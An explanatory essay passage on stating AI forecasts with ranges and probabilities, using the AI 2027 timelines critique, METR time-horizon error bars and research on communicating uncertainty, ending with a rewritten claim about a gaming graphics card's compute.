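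A forecast date also has to allow for the possibility that the event never happens. If there is any chance of that, the mean wait is infinite. The median is much steadier, and giving "never" a 10% chance delays the card's median by less than two years. The median is therefore the best single date to report, along with an early and a late percentile and the probability that the event never happens.

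### A year in the title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, its launch post, describes a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The post's subtitle is "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

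The scenario's year, 2027, was closer to a mode than a median. None of its authors had a median of 2027, and the group defended the year as plausible. Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, a Bulgarian report that draws on *The Guardian*, notes that the team had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some members expected a later date. But nearly a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, and far more of them will have remembered the title than the qualification.

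In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, gives the model's central estimates as May 2031 for AI that writes software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Bulgarian headline was that AI's destruction of humanity had been postponed. Kokotajlo wrote on X that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published its earlier forecast, and were now a bit longer still.

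The forecast for the full automation of coding did move back by three to five years. But the 2027 in the title was a likely year for automated coding, while the 2034 in the update was a central estimate for superintelligence, a later milestone, so the two dates aren't directly comparable. Including months in the new dates added to the confusion. 一色 points out that "May 2031" is a representative value from a probability model, and doubts that any simulation can predict the month.

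*Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary from November 2026, covers another update from the AI Futures Project, this time towards shorter timelines. The commentator disagrees with the project and puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which suggests that the project's own figure is 50% or more. In about a year and a half, the headline date had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and most of the way back. A range from 2027 to the mid-2030s would have covered all of these dates. Both ends of such a range matter for planning. *Quickly, There's No Time* concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes there is time after 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens by then.

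#### What the headline hid

The more serious criticism of AI 2027 concerned the model behind the date. In June 2025 a computational physicist went through the code of the timelines forecast, which estimates when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. One of its two methods starts with 15 minutes as the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability at the time, and estimates how long that length will take to reach a threshold. One forecaster set the threshold at tasks that take a person six weeks, and another at tasks that take ten years.

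They gave about 40% to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the next 3.6, and so on. The critic added up the series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI therefore passes every threshold, however high, within 45 months. The starting point hardly matters. When someone lowered the initial task length by almost eleven orders of magnitude, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

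This is a good reason not to report a mode alone. An AI that could barely begin a task would have had nearly the same "most likely" year as the real systems of 2025, so that year depended on the assumed curve and very little on what AI could do. The original write-up gave the 10% without a range and supported it only briefly. It mentioned the faster curve, but in a table and an expandable note, where few readers would have found it.

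Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, first answered that the median did respond to the starting point, and that it was reasonable to concentrate probability around 2027 and 2028 because growth in compute would probably slow after that. He later agreed that the model gave unreasonable results when the starting length was very low. He said the group had in effect fitted the faster curve to the current task length, and would have thought such rapid growth much less likely from a lower one. He also agreed that the write-up should make the assumption more prominent. A revised version put a range on the 10%.

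He disagreed that the exercise was worthless, arguing that any forecast of this kind needs some intuitive estimates and that publishing them in a model lets other people see them. The critic's work supports this, since nobody could have summed that series if the group had published only a predicted year. But the public had mostly seen a year and a story, so an assumption that decides the date should be stated next to it.

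### Error bars on the present

The critic also objected that the model set the starting length at exactly 15 minutes in every run, even though the source of that figure, the AI-testing nonprofit METR, showed wide error bars. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Human experts attempt a set of mostly software tasks to establish how long each one takes a person. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rate as the tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works.

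The estimates become imprecise when an agent can do nearly everything in the test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range. Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

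The newest figures come from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had calculated the same yearly rate from the previous update and warned that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

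Suppose someone uses these figures to forecast when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 40 hours, that takes 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months, which gives July 2027. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is proportionally as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, its horizon could be anywhere from about 18 to 220 hours. A horizon of 18 hours would take about a year to reach 167, while one of 220 is already past it. The newer test includes longer tasks, so the true interval may well be narrower, but the forecast would still need a range of several months on either side of July 2027. With the seven-month doubling time that METR used to report, the same uncertainty in the horizon would shift the date by twice as much.

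Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how a stated range helps us judge a forecast afterwards. In January she predicted the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. If the best model's horizon in November is about 40 hours, the result is around her 80th percentile with a month to go. Her median would then be too low, but she gave about a one in five chance to a result at least that high. If she had given only the median, we couldn't tell whether she had been careless or a bit unlucky.

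Her range is also about as wide as the measurement error in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a model METR had already tested. Both have a spread of roughly a quarter of an order of magnitude, though she was forecasting a figure for the end of the year, eleven months away.

#### What the interval leaves out

METR's interval doesn't include every source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

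A tenfold gain in time horizon isn't always the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who fits one straight line through both ranges assumes that each tenfold gain is equally hard.

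The largest omission is the difference between how AI performs on tests and how it performs at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, compares estimates derived from METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The test-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about 18 months at METR's doubling time, and longer if the same article is right that progress inside OpenAI has been much slower than the tests suggest.

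Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and they need longer than an employee who knows the company's code. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The error bars don't account for either difference. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers how Opus 4.6 would do on more tasks of the same kind, but many people quote it as if it covered work in general.

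### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Some people say they leave out the range because the public would stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments on 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words.

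This supports giving the range in figures, but the support is weaker for AI forecasts, because official statistics are rarely uncertain by even a factor of ten. A reader who learns that a forecaster's 80% interval covers five orders of magnitude may reasonably trust the forecaster less, but hiding the interval would only delay that loss of trust until the forecast failed.

Wording also affects how people respond to a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and that they interpret words such as "unlikely" differently when the consequences are serious. They suggest giving the probability of both outcomes. For the card, these are a 24% chance that it is fast enough and a 76% chance that it is too slow.

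### The graphics-card claim, rewritten

"A gaming graphics card is human-level" names no quantity, range, probability, condition or date. With the figures from the simulation, it becomes:

> As of December 2026, an RTX 4090 has about a 24% chance of being fast enough to run software that does cognitive tasks as well and as quickly as people do, if somebody writes such software and it fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. This assumes the card reaches about 4×10¹³ FLOP/s in practice, and the compute requirement has a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an 80% chance of lying between 3×10¹² and 4×10¹⁷. If speed at a given price keeps growing by 35 to 60% a year, the chance for a new card at the same price will reach 50% in about 2030 and 90% in about 2046.

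The 24% is a judgement about the brain, so the forecaster should say whose judgement it is. Byrnes, who gives 75% for a card of this kind, could fill in the same template with his own median and range. Readers could then see that the two disagree about the requirement even though they agree about the card.

Few people will repeat a paragraph that long. A headline could read, "A 2022 gaming card has about a one-in-four chance of being fast enough for human-level AI, if anyone can write the software." The range and the later dates can go in the first paragraph below it. The probability and the condition have to stay in the headline, because dropping them would bring back the claim that the card is fast enough.
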